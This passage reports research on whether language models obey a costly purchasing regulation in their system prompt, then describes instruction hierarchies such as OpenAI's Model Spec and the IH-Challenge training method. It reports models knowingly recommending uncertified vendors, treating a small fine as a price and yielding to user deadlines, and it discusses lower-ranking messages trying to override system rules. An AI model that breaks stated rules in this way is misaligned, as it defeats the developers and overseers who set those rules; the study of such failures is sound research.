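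Three models show how differently the same changes could affect compliance.

| Model | Command, no fine | Command, small fine | Information, no fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (xAI) | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 100% | 34% | 40% |

With only 25 attempts per combination, a gap of a few points could be chance, but Gemini's drop from 100% to 34% could not. The prompt still contained the command, and the researchers had added only that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, exactly the price difference between the cheaper certified vendor and the cheapest vendor. Since the company would probably not have to pay the fine, breaking the rule was cheaper on average. When the fine was large and an audit likely, Gemini again complied every time.

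Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study by Gneezy and Rustichini in which daycare centres began fining parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, apparently because they saw the fine as a price. Mentioning the small fine lowered Grok's compliance from 60% to 8% when the regulation was presented only as information, but had no such effect when it was presented as a command.

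With the informational wording, a manager's permission to choose any vendor reduced compliance to zero in 15 of 48 combinations of model and fine. With the same wording and a small fine, an employee's urgent deadline reduced compliance to 9% or less in every model.

The models seldom overlooked the regulation when they broke it. Their explanations mentioned it in 96% of 6,743 noncompliant responses, often acknowledging the rule before recommending an uncertified vendor. When asked neutrally to double-check their answers, the models often switched to a certified vendor.

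### Obedience, commanding language or separate habits

These results could mean that models have a general tendency to obey stated rules, but that other aims can outweigh it. Nearly every model followed the plain command despite the cost, and most violations came with some acknowledgement of the rule. On this reading, Gemini's aim of saving money outweighed the rule only when the prompt gave an argument for saving money. But this explanation fits almost any result unless we know in advance how strong each aim is. It would be more useful if each model's tendency to obey were stable, and Okamoto and colleagues report that results in the basic conditions predicted how each model behaved under pressure.

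Another possibility is that the models respond to commanding language. Grok's results fit this explanation, since its compliance fell by 40 points when the command was reworded as information. When the system prompt also ordered it to follow all laws whatever the user asked, Grok's compliance under pressure from employees rose by an average of 76 points at the two lowest levels of enforcement. However, Gemini broke the rule even when the prompt still contained the word "requires", and GPT-OSS complied almost as often without a command as with one.

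Following rules well also requires some sensitivity to wording. Grok and DeepSeek V3.2 complied far less when the researchers changed "expects" to "recommends". A careful human reader might do the same, because a recommendation is optional.

The models may instead have separate habits that depend on how each developer trained them. When the regulation was a command, mentioning a small fine lowered compliance most in Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4, both made by Google. But no other developer had two models in the study, so this may be a coincidence. With the informational wording, the small fine also lowered compliance by more than 50 points in models from three other developers. In *Inverse IFEval*, OpenAI's models scored from 31% to 94% on deliberately wrong answers, so models from one developer can differ as much as models from different developers. Developers' descriptions of their post-training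 did not predict compliance either.

Models seem to have a general tendency to follow rules in the prompt, and their training determines how strong it is against a particular aim. Commanding language alone cannot explain Gemini's behavior. If models had learned entirely separate habits for different rules, it would be surprising that so many obeyed the same costly command. This second point is weaker evidence, though, because corporate purchasing rules are common and the models may have been trained to follow similar ones. An arbitrary rule that cost the company money, such as the river rule, would have been a stricter test.

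These results do not isolate the effect of instruction tuning, because all twelve models had also been through much more post-training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback or practice at using software tools. Okamoto and colleagues suggest that training to help users competes with training to respect laws and social norms, but they did not compare models at different stages of training. The study therefore shows how finished assistants treat a rule when following it has drawbacks, and a base model with light instruction tuning might behave quite differently.

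### Ranking rules by source

In the purchasing experiment, the regulation and the instruction to care about cost were both in the system prompt, so neither came from a higher authority. Many developers now train models to follow the higher-ranked source when instructions from different sources conflict.

OpenAI publishes its ranking of instructions in the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), every policy and instruction has an authority level, and when two conflict, a model should follow the letter and spirit of the one with higher authority. Users and developers cannot override hard rules, such as the one against helping to build a bomb, but they can override many defaults. For example, a user who asks for a humorous roast should generally get one, despite a default policy against abuse.

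UCSF's *OpenAI Policies & Instructions* lists the levels in the December 2025 version as root, system, developer and user. In the October version, OpenAI (2025) states that a model should obey users and developers except in specific categories that call for a refusal or a safer answer. Obeying ordinary instructions is thus an explicit goal of training, no longer just a hoped-for side effect of tuning on examples.

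Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give the ranking a precise form. They rank system messages first, then developer messages, user messages and the output of tools such as search engines. Start with the set of all possible responses, B₀, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that satisfy source i. Working down from the highest rank,

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if some response is in both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

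Suppose a system prompt requires every sentence to end with the name of a river, and a user asks why bread rises. The model can satisfy both, so it should explain bread and name rivers. If the user then says to stop naming rivers, the model cannot satisfy both instructions and should keep naming them, because the system prompt ranks higher. This ranking does not apply to the model's own habits, which the formula does not include. It also does not settle a conflict within one message, such as the one in Penny's system prompt.

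Guo and colleagues trained a model to follow rules even when lower-ranking messages conflicted with them. They used simple rules that a program can check, such as including the word "kiwi" or writing only valid JSON. Because the rules were simple, a failure was more likely to be due to the conflict and not to the difficulty of the task. Another model wrote the conflicting messages, and reinforcement learning rewarded responses that followed the rules. The training also included harmless requests that looked forbidden, so that the model could not succeed by refusing everything.

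Training GPT-5-Mini on conflicting instructions raised its average score on 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. Some of the tests included kinds of conflict absent from the training data. Scores rose from 84% to 95% on one set of conflicts between system and user messages, and from 83% to 95% on conflicts between developer and user messages. The model's general chat answers became slightly worse, winning 66% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model, down from 71%.

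Training on a few simple rules thus made the model better at following other rules under pressure, which resembles the general tendency that the disposition view describes. But its score on conflicts between system and developer messages was 86% both before and after training, and a general habit of following the higher-ranking source should have raised that score too.

Other researchers train the model explicitly on each pair of sources. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the same basic rule with five levels: the platform's policies, the developer's system prompt, settings for an individual user, the user's message, and data or tool output. The model has to learn which source prevails in each of the ten possible pairs.
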